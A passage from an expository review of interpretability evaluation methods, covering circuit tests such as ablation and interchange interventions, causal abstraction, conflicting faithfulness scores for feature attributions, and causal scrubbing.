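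The researchers also tested whether a constant bias could reproduce the mistakes. They left the original circuit unchanged and raised the logit of the repeated name by a fixed amount, chosen so that the circuit lost about as many right answers as it did with the 63 additions. This reproduced 20.4% of the mistakes, so the added heads contribute information about which sentences GPT-2 small will get wrong.

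Some of that information comes from the object being given. In one sentence, Courtney gives a bone to Sara, but GPT-2 small predicts that the recipient is Courtney. The larger circuit reproduced 137 of the model's mistakes that the original circuit did not. Replacing what the added heads read from the object word with what they would have read from "snack" corrected 107 of these. Holding the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed during the replacement eliminated 68 of those corrections, so much of the object's influence passes through heads that were already in the original circuit.

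The three-step algorithm doesn't depend on whether John gives away a drink or a bone. It is a good summary of what GPT-2 small achieves on most sentences, but the model's computation evidently includes something else.

Zhang and colleagues call error reproduction a necessary but not sufficient test, and one of their experiments shows why. For a circuit in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, they added a fixed correction to the score of each answer letter on the science questions. Agreement on mistakes rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and agreement on right answers rose from 59.3% to 70.3%, but the correction didn't identify any more of the model's mechanism.

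### Does each part do what its name says?

The label given to a part of a circuit needs its own test. Wang and colleagues tested the label "name mover heads" by calculating what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that these heads copy names, and it doesn't depend on how well the whole circuit performs.

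Ablation alone can mislead researchers about what part of a network does. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose a country's capital from two options and selected the 12 neurons whose removal seemed to matter most. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the 12 neurons had a similar effect on new questions. From these ablations alone, a researcher might have labelled the neurons "knowledge of capitals".

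But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with activations from questions about other countries, the answers hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question. The model's answers depended on the neurons having roughly those activations, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular capital.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components such as attention heads rely heavily on the same components whatever the task. Removing those components does a lot of damage, but that is weak evidence of how the model solves any one task.

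A better test is to predict a different effect for each part. Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example in Llama 3.1 8B and sorted 23 neurons into six groups, including "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". They multiplied the activations of each group by a chosen factor. Suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capitals of other states, as the group's label suggests. Changing the "state" group did not alter the model's top answer. The circuit as a whole may still be useful, but this experiment does not support the role assigned to the "state" group.

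### Testing a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network, then changes both in the same way. If the network follows the algorithm, both should always give the same output after these changes.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z.

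The network outputs 6 when given 1, 2 and 3. The researcher then gives it 4, 5 and 6 and records the activation at L. Next, the researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replaces the activation at L with the recorded one. If L holds x + y, the network should add 4 + 5 to 3 and output 12. This swap is called an interchange intervention.

An output of 12 would fit the hypothesis, but also some others. The table shows what the network should output if L holds something else, first with the activation from 4, 5 and 6 and then with one from 4, 6 and 9.

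| What L holds | Swap from 4, 5, 6 | Swap from 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x only | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The numbers 4, 5 and 6 are each three more than their counterparts in 1, 2 and 3, so replacing any two adds six to the sum. A single successful swap is therefore weak evidence. Geiger and colleagues require the network's output to match the algorithm's for every pair of inputs, including when the part that holds z is swapped. For large networks, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

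This is a better test than training a classifier to read x + y from the activation at L, because a network can hold information that it never uses. Geiger and colleagues tried their method on two networks trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. The more accurate network partly followed the logical algorithm used to label the data, while the other, which was right only 46% of the time, did not.

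If the variable doesn't correspond to a distinct set of neurons, researchers first apply a map to the activations, usually a rotation, and then swap some of the resulting coordinates. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls these swaps distributed interchange interventions. A rotation is linear, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones.

### Several algorithms can pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that passing every swap doesn't settle which algorithm a network uses. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

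The network was small enough for the researchers to try every circuit, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways that were consistent with their activations. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms' variables to neurons with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

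These counts somewhat exaggerate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, even though a network can compute the same thing in both. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which leaves few swaps that could tell two algorithms apart.

However, larger networks made the problem worse. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of valid matches from 8 to 3,700, and of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

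Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but Yavuz tested every subset of small groups of neurons. To answer one question, the model had to get from *The Lion King* to Simba, and from Simba to Scar. When Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question whose answer was "Simba", the model answered "Simba" instead of "Scar". In many cases, fewer neurons were enough. Yavuz also looked for pairs of subsets that had no neuron in common and could each change the answer alone. Among the questions where copying all 12 neurons changed the answer, such pairs existed for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. They were less common when the model was confident, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results.

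Two such subsets may be parts of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that Llama-2 7B has interchangeable pathways that write the answer at the same time. If so, an explanation that describes only one pathway is true but incomplete. Explanations that propose different algorithms for the same computation are harder to reconcile. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses a published case in which two research teams proposed contradictory mechanisms for how the same model performed a task.

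### Maps that make any algorithm fit

Another problem is that if any reversible map is allowed, interchange interventions can match essentially any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed (as texts can), that different inputs always produce different activations, that some activation at each layer leads to each possible answer, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables.

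Roughly, the result holds because the activation still determines the whole input. A complicated enough map can therefore compute any variable in the algorithm from the activation and output its value as a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map can convert the coordinates back into an activation that leads to the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

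Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used a reversible neural network as the map and tested an algorithm for IOI on Pythia models of several sizes. The interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a sufficiently complex map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. With linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

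A high score with an unrestricted map is not evidence that a network follows the algorithm. Linear maps avoid this problem, but they assume that networks store information linearly, and some may not. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

### Choosing between accounts that pass

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on which maps one allows. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit, since each map gives a way of controlling the network, but they deny that every such algorithm explains the network well. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs or after more training, and an artificial map is unlikely to help with that.

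They support linear maps partly for this reason. In one study they cite, variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency. They acknowledge that small networks trained to repeat sequences can store information non-linearly, but they knew of no variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model. Linear maps seem a sensible default for language models, as long as researchers state that they assume variables are stored linearly.

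Sutter and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show whether a map will work on new inputs, and they describe the maps in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting. But in their experiments, models with random weights still scored 100% on prompts not used to train the maps, so testing on new prompts of the same kind is not enough. The test inputs have to differ from the training prompts in ways that the algorithm covers and an artificial map probably would not.

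Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest further criteria for choosing between explanations, including simplicity and whether someone could easily adjust the explanation to fit contrary evidence. These criteria seem useful for rejecting contrived explanations, but more than one explanation may still satisfy them. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity could not single out one explanation, and it would be odd to reject a different algorithm because its circuit had one more neuron.

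Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting several valid accounts, as physicists do with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which give the same predictions. This is reasonable for predicting a model's answers if the accounts agree on them, but riskier for removing a behaviour. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, other heads began copying the name. An account containing only the original name movers could have predicted the intact model's answers very well, but someone who relied on it to stop the model from naming Mary would probably have failed.

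## Why can two faithfulness scores disagree about the same explanation?

Unlike a circuit, a heat map over the words of a prompt is meant to show only which parts of the input mattered. "Mattered" can mean that a word was enough to produce the answer, or that the model would have answered differently without it. Researchers have built faithfulness scores on these and other meanings, so two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

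### Keeping words and deleting them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for explanations that select a set of words R from a text x. If s is the probability that the model gives to its original answer, the scores are

SUFF(R) = s(x) − s(R alone)

COMP(R) = s(x) − s(x without R)

The first, sufficiency, is how much the model's confidence drops when it sees only the selected words instead of the whole text, so lower is better. The second, comprehensiveness, is how much its confidence drops when those words are deleted from the text, so higher is better.

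Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.9 if a text contains both words A and B or both words C and D, and 0.1 otherwise. The text contains all four words, and an explanation may select two of them.

| Selected words | Probability with only these words | Sufficiency loss | Probability without these words | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0 (best) | 0.9 | 0 (worst) |
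| A and C | 0.1 | 0.8 (worst) | 0.1 | 0.8 (best) |

The words A and B are enough for the answer, but the model still gives it when they are deleted, because C and D remain. Deleting A and C removes the answer because it breaks both pairs, though A and C can't produce the answer by themselves. The model's rule is fully known, so the disagreement isn't due to measurement error. Selecting A and B is correct as a claim that these words are enough for the answer, but not as a claim that the answer depends on them.

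The two scores no longer conflict if the explanation can include three words. A, B and C together get the best possible value on both scores, and so does the whole text. Longer selections have an advantage, so DeYoung and colleagues fix the length in advance, for example at the average number of words that people marked as evidence. Even perfect scores on both don't reveal the model's rule, because the list "A, B, C" doesn't show that C matters only together with D.

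DeYoung and colleagues also compared three ways of scoring words on seven datasets: attention weights; gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each word's representation; and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs on altered copies of the text. Gradients had better comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, but attention had better sufficiency on five, by only about 0.01. LIME beat both on both scores in six of the seven. So the two scores mostly agreed that LIME was best and disagreed about the other two methods, which were close on sufficiency.

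### Predicting how far the output falls

Many attribution methods give each input feature a number instead of selecting a few. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat these numbers as predictions. If φ is the list of numbers and I is a change that turns the input x into x − I, the predicted fall in the output is φ·I, the sum of each feature's number times its change. Infidelity is the average squared error of the prediction:

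INFD(φ) = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

A lower score is better. E is an average over changes drawn from an intervention distribution. The researcher has to choose this distribution, which is a set of changes and their frequencies. If each change deletes some words, φ·I is the sum of the deleted words' numbers.

The choice makes a large difference in the four-word example. If the researcher deletes one word at a time, the probability never falls, because one pair always remains intact. The attribution with the lowest infidelity then gives every word a score of 0. If the researcher deletes two words at random, the probability falls by 0.8 for four of the six possible pairs, and the best attribution gives every word about 0.27. Each attribution is the best summary of its own experiment, but a reader who saw only the zeros might conclude that none of the words mattered.

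Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known methods minimise infidelity, each for a different intervention distribution. The gradient is the best attribution for ever smaller changes to one feature at a time. Occlusion, which scores a feature by how far the output falls without it, is best for removing one whole feature at a time. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, is best for a certain weighting of all possible sets of features. In the example, each word has a Shapley value of 0.2. A researcher who compares these methods by infidelity therefore largely determines which one scores best by choosing the changes.

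### Three choices behind every score

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a small model and three attributions for the same output, such that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each put a different attribution first. To locate the source of such conflicts, they write faithfulness scores in a common form:

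Faith(e) = A[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation and ν is a distribution of comparisons. It determines which altered inputs to run through the model and how often to use each. The rule ℓ assigns a number to the model's response to one comparison ω, and higher numbers favour the explanation. A combines these numbers into one, usually their mean. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, with the selected words removed from the text, and ℓ gives the fall in probability.

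Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published scores in this form. They require each rewritten score to rank every pair of explanations in the same order as the original.

| Score | Altered input | What counts in favour of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution | The attribution predicts the change in output |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, replaced by baseline values | The output falls further for sets with a higher total attribution |
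| Comprehensiveness | Selected words deleted | The output falls |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked features altered, in growing numbers | The output falls early |
| Prediction gap on important features | Noise added to top-ranked features | The output changes in either direction |
| Sufficiency | Only the selected words kept | The output stays high |
| Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image | The output rises early |
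| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise added to the other features | The output barely changes |

All of them use the mean except faithfulness correlation, which uses the correlation between the falls in output and the total attributions.

Small differences in how two scores are defined can reverse the verdict. Suppose that altering a highlighted feature makes the model more confident in its answer. This worsens the explanation's comprehensiveness score but improves its score on the prediction gap on important features, which ignores the direction of the change. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) makes a related distinction between checking that features marked as important matter and checking that the unmarked ones don't. It also warns that the baseline values used to replace features significantly affect the result.

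### One requirement, left incomplete

Shanklin and colleagues argue that two faithfulness scores can disagree mainly because the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete and doesn't settle what the explanation claims. On their account, faithfulness is a single requirement, that an explanation be accurate about the model's behaviour. Two measures can also disagree because people have rival concepts of the thing measured, as they do with fairness, or because each measures one agreed quantity with some error.

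A heat map or a set of highlighted words has no definite meaning either, so it can't be accurate or inaccurate until someone specifies what it means.

The argument that measurement error doesn't explain the disagreement is convincing. The rewritten scores match the originals exactly, so they would disagree even if researchers could compute them perfectly. The four-word example also shows this.

The argument against rival concepts is weaker. Shanklin and colleagues point out that all eight scores judge an explanation by the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. But their common form admits only scores of this type, so the agreement follows partly from what they chose to include. By their own account, the view that an explanation is faithful only when the model's internal computation runs through it would be a rival concept. Many circuit researchers hold something close to this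 view, and could accept the whole analysis while denying that any of the eight scores measures faithfulness.

Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and selections of input features that explain one output of a fixed model. Their conclusion therefore doesn't cover tests that retrain the model after removing features, or interventions on activations. They also leave open whether the choice of baseline is part of the explanation's claim or only a source of error in testing it.

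### Reasons for refusing a loan

If the requirement is incomplete, we have to use the explanation's purpose to help complete it. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. A notice must state the principal reasons for the refusal, and the official interpretation of Regulation B, the rule that governs these notices, says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

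Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values. Their procedure starts from a reference profile that the model would approve and switches its factors to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order. It then averages how much each factor's switch adds to the log-odds of default (the logarithm of the odds that the applicant will fail to repay). The notice names the factors with the highest averages.

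Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant who has a short credit history and high utilization, meaning much of the available credit is used. Together these two factors add 4 to the log-odds, but either one alone adds nothing. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. When the factors are switched one at a time, whichever of credit history and utilization switches second adds the full 4. Each comes second in half of the possible orders, so each gets an average of 2. A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists the delinquency and the inquiries.

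But correcting either the credit history or the utilization alone would remove the full 4, more than correcting either of the named factors would. Suppose the applicant is 3.5 above the cut-off and the utilization figure is wrong because of a clerical error. Fixing the error would turn the refusal into an approval, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check that figure.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, measured on the log-odds, also disagree about this applicant. The notice that names the delinquency and the inquiries, which is also the one chosen using Shapley values, scores highest on sufficiency because those two factors add 5.5 by themselves, more than any other two. A notice that names the delinquency and one of the joint factors scores higher on comprehensiveness because correcting those two would remove 7.

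Shanklin and colleagues show that a lender's ranking can also fail when it is based on how much correcting each factor alone would help. If the 4 were added whenever either joint factor was bad, correcting only one of them would remove nothing, so neither would get any credit.

Shanklin and colleagues consider the purposes of the notices. One is to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their real grounds. Another is to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications. This second purpose counts against the Shapley ranking in this example. But the regulation doesn't require lenders to describe how a factor hurt the applicant, and it doesn't settle how to divide a joint effect. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open.

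A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, so the reference profile should be that of someone close to the cut-off. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each factor.

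### Are the scores too unreliable to use?

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the disagreements. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, they judge the existing scores "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They trained decision trees on images of simple shapes. A decision tree reaches its output by checking one pixel after another, so they could see which pixels each tree had used and treat those pixels as the perfect explanation.

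Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested four scores on this explanation, and none was perfect. They expected three of the scores to be 1, but these averaged 0.79, 0.78 and 0.22. The fourth, infidelity, should have been 0 but averaged about 6 and reached 481 on one image. When the images had textured backgrounds, the first two averages fell to 0.30 and 0.49. The researchers attribute this fall to the unnatural images produced by altering pixels.

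Some of the apparent failures in this experiment may come from testing the explanations for something they were not designed to show. The researchers weighted the pixels by impurity, a quantity used in building the tree, and not by how much each pixel affected the output for that image. Such an explanation can correctly identify which pixels the tree checked and still predict changes in the output poorly, and infidelity measures those predictions. The score that averaged 0.22 measures how far the output falls as pixels are altered, and there is no reason to expect a fall of exactly 1 when the explanation is correct.

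Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) provide stronger evidence of unreliability in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. On one image classifier, they compared four attribution methods with an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without consulting the network. One test altered the most relevant pixels first, and a second altered the least relevant first. The two tests ranked the methods in roughly opposite orders, and the edge detector was among the best in the second. A third score, based on altering single pixels, had correlations of 0 to 0.34 with the first test and was slightly negatively correlated with the second.

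Shanklin and colleagues can explain part of this disagreement, since altering the most relevant pixels tests a different claim from altering the least relevant ones. But Tomsett and colleagues found that the ranking of the methods could also change when they replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average colour. Few people who read a heat map have either replacement in mind, so this change looks more like a flaw in the measurement than a choice between two meanings of the explanation.

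Each score also ranked the methods inconsistently from one image to the next. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means chance, the highest agreement was 0.48, below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as a minimum. This inconsistency is weaker evidence against the scores, because a sound score would also change its ranking if different methods worked best on different images. Tomsett and colleagues present their results, which come from one model and one task, as an illustration of what can go wrong.

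Scores for text can conflict just as sharply on a single example. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares four explanations of why a model rated a one-line film review as positive. LIME's explanation ranked first on how many of the top words had to be deleted before the model's answer changed, but last on sufficiency. For an explanation made by leaving out one word at a time, the two ranks were reversed.

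Chan and colleagues then checked how often each score ranked an explanation from a real attribution method above randomly assigned numbers. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did so about 74 to 77% of the time, averaged over three sets of texts, compared with 50% for guessing. Treating that ranking as correct assumes that the real methods are more faithful than random numbers, which is plausible but not guaranteed for every text. A score that is right about three times out of four can be useful for comparing methods over thousands of texts, but it is a poor basis for certifying a single explanation, such as the one in a credit notice.

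Faithfulness scores can disagree about written explanations as well as those based on input features. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness scores to explanations that language models wrote for their answers to commonsense questions. Averaged over four models, 48% of the explanations were faithful by one score and unfaithful by the other.

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) notes that researchers typically use a single method to evaluate faithfulness, so results from different studies are often incompatible. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) recommends that researchers report the assumptions behind every attribution, including the baseline and the changes made to the input. Reporting them is necessary but probably not enough, because a developer could still try several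 scores and publish the most flattering one. It would be safer to state the explanation's claim and choose the score that tests it, before seeing any results.

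## Which interventions was the explanation tested under?

The baseline that replaces a deleted word or pixel can change an attribution's score, and the same problem arises when researchers ablate a component inside the network. The next layer still needs an input, so every ablation replaces the component's output with another value. The choice of value can determine whether a circuit passes the test.

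### Four ways to remove a component

Let A(x) be a component's value on input x, and M(x, a) the model's output when a researcher sets that component to a. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare several replacements, including these four:

| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Does the output depend on the component having a value other than zero? |
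| Mean | E[A(X′)] | Does the output depend on how the component departs from its average? |
| Resample | A(X′) | Does the component's value have to come from this input? |
| Optimal | a* = the constant a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] | How well could the model do if this component carried no information about the input? |

X and X′ are inputs drawn independently from the task, E is the average over them, and L measures how far the ablated output is from M(X), the intact model's output. The component's importance is the average of L after the replacement.

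Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. They find this constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. In theory, optimal ablation never gives a component more importance than zero, mean or resample ablation does, because zero and the mean are also constants, and resampling is a random mixture of constants, which can't have a lower average loss than the best one.

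A fifth method, called counterfactual or interchange ablation, uses a replacement that does depend on x. It pairs each prompt with another that has the same form but different details, such as other names, and replaces the component's value on the first prompt with its value on the second.

### A component that is both essential and irrelevant

If a component A is +1 on half of a task's inputs and −1 on the other half, and the model outputs A², its output is always 1.

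| Ablation | Value in place of A | Output | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | Essential |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | Essential |
| Resample | +1 or −1 | 1 | Irrelevant |
| Optimal | +1 (or −1) | 1 | Irrelevant |

Zero and mean ablation correctly show that the output depends on A's magnitude. The output is 1 only because that magnitude is 1, so deleting the component to save memory would break the model. Resampling also correctly shows that the output doesn't depend on A's sign, which is the only thing about A that differs between inputs. A researcher looking for the information that determines the answer can therefore ignore A.

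The verdicts mislead only when someone states them without naming the intervention. "Essential" suggests that A carries information about the input, which it doesn't. "Irrelevant" suggests that the model would work without A, which is false unless something else supplies the constant.

The result of resampling also depends on where the replacement values come from. If A is +3 or −3 on other kinds of text, drawing values from all text would sometimes raise the output to 9, and A would look important again.

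*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a similar case in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are x's. One connection carries the tokens' positions to an attention head. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling the connection preserves them, but zeroing it erases them.

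An earlier study had counted this connection as part of the true circuit, and three discovery methods based on resampling seemed not to recover that circuit fully. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on single connections and used resampling to redefine the true circuit. All three methods then recovered it perfectly.

In a language model, the part that stays constant across prompts may be the task. Every IOI prompt calls for a name, so averaging activations over similar prompts preserves the information that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if the goal is only to learn how the model completes the task once a name is called for. The 12 neurons that Yavuz found in the capitals task fit this pattern. Zeroing them hurt performance, but replacing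 their activations with those from questions about other countries had little effect.

### Damage done by the replacement

An ablation can hurt a model's performance in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information the model needed, and only this part of the performance loss measures what the component contributed. Spoofing adds false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

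To estimate how much of the damage comes from spoofing, Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLP layers one at a time on IOI. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of the loss under resampling and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. All four methods remove all the information the component carries about the particular prompt, so the extra loss must come from the replacement values. Even mean ablation, the mildest of the other three, made the median component look about three times as important as optimal ablation did.

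A weakness of optimal ablation is that its constant can carry information about the task, as the constant 1 does in the A² example, even though it can't carry information about a particular prompt. The risk probably grows when researchers ablate everything outside a circuit and tune thousands of constants at once. The tuned constants could then repair a circuit that doesn't work on its own.

### How far do circuit scores move?

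Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit from Wang and colleagues, dividing the circuit's preference for the right name by the preference of the full model. The original method of testing gave 87%. Small changes to the method moved the score a long way:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
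| Ablate at every token position, including those in the circuit | Lower |
| Compute the mean over more prompts | Higher |
| Take a percentage for each prompt and then average, instead of the reverse | Much higher |

Some combinations scored above 100%. Others scored below 0%, which would mean that the circuit prefers the wrong name. On a few individual prompts, the score reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating connections if the circuit consists of connections, and ablating at specific positions if it specifies positions. But for the IOI circuit, the test that follows this advice gave a median score well over 100%. Had the original researchers seen a result like that, they would have had much less confidence in their circuit and might have chosen different connections.

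That work used small models and circuits that people had found by hand, but newer circuits can be just as sensitive. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) fine-tunes a model so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections. The procedure repeatedly cuts the weakest connections and trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining connections. Each cut connection carries the activation from a partner prompt with a different answer. Senthil Kumar doesn't set cut connections to zero because that could make a connection seem important when the model was only reacting to unfamiliar values.

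In one task, the model must fill in the right argument name in a Python function's documentation. Under interchange ablation, the smallest circuits that the procedure accepted scored 0.97 in Gemma-3-1B and 1.00 in Llama-3.2-3B. Under mean ablation, circuits for this task scored 0.00 in both models, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. Guessing among the four possible names would score 0.25, so a score of 0.00 suggests that the averages pushed the model towards wrong names and did not merely remove information.

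Interchange ablation isn't neutral either. On a task about matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, guessing would be right half the time. When Senthil Kumar cut every connection, accuracy in the eight models was between 0.15 and 0.38, because the cut connections now carried evidence for the opposite answer. A circuit that passes this test has outweighed contrary evidence, which is different from working when the rest of the network contributes no evidence.

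Fine-tuning doesn't seem to cause the sensitivity. Ordinary circuits with a similar share of connections removed were about as sensitive, and those that withstood a change of ablation generally kept most of the network. Senthil Kumar used the same ablation for every circuit in the size comparisons, so those comparisons are fair. But a claim that three connections are enough for a task holds only for the ablation used to test it.

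One response is to report two interventions separately. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 50 B's and 150 C's, or the reverse, and measured how much swapping the counts shifted the model's preference between two answer words. They then chose sets of attention heads and scored them on removal and recovery. Removal is how much of the shift disappears when the heads' outputs are set to zero. Recovery is how closely the shift reappears when the heads' outputs are replaced with their averages from prompts with the opposite counts.

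For prompts with all the C's first, one set of 12 heads scored 0.655 on removal and 0.759 on recovery. Another set of 12, chosen by a different method, scored 0.704 on removal and 0.648 on recovery. It took both tests to show that the first set is better for changing the model's answer in a controlled way and the second is better for suppressing the effect.

### Causal scrubbing

A stricter approach lets the explanation determine the replacements. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) treats an explanation as a claim about which activations researchers can resample without changing the behaviour.

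Suppose a model has to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An explanation claims that one neuron carries only the type of the opening mark, single or double, and that certain other neurons play no part. To test this, the researcher replaces the first neuron's value with its value on a random program that opened its string with the same mark. The supposedly irrelevant neurons get their values from any random programs. The researcher applies the same rule to everything that feeds into the first neuron, back to the input, with new random programs at each step. If the explanation is right, the model should still close strings as well as before.

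This test is demanding because it checks what information each part doesn't use as well as what it does. If the first neuron also carried the string's length, and the model needed it, the swap would replace that length with another string's and performance would fall. Mean ablation of the rest of the network would leave that neuron unchanged, so it wouldn't reveal the problem.

Causal scrubbing can't detect when an explanation wrongly claims that an irrelevant feature matters. In the A² example, the claim that A is irrelevant passes, because resampling A never changes the output. But the false claim that the sign of A matters also passes, since it only restricts resampling to values with the same sign. An explanation that allows no swaps at all passes automatically, so researchers still need to check whether a simpler explanation would do. The amount of computation is also a problem. Miller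 and colleagues point out that the method treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Why some very clear circuits fall short

The quotation-mark task comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The OpenAI researchers trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This made the circuits small enough to draw in full. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 connections. Circuits like this one perform their tasks when everything else in the model is fixed at its mean, and removing them severely harms the model's performance.

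Gao and colleagues nevertheless say that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, which they summarise in two conditions. The first is that any two values of a node that supposedly mean the same thing must be interchangeable. For instance, if a node's value means only "single" or "double", its exact strength shouldn't matter. To test this, they inserted a step function at every node, so that each could take only two values. The circuits for some tasks still worked, but those for others did not.

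Some of these failures are less serious than they sound. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, one node has three levels, for positions outside a list, inside one list and inside two. Restricting it to two values destroys information that a correct explanation would include. The activations of other nodes grow steadily through the text, which makes the model attend more to recent tokens, so an explanation of those nodes has to account for the strength of their activations.

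The second condition is that any node outside the circuit can be replaced with any value it took during training. Gao and colleagues replaced these nodes only with their mean values. In early experiments, they found that the second condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

They defend using the mean by arguing that unnatural values matter only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and should usually hurt performance even then. Mean ablation would therefore be more likely to make a good circuit look bad than to make a bad circuit look good. The A² example supports this, since the mean made a component that carries no useful information look essential.

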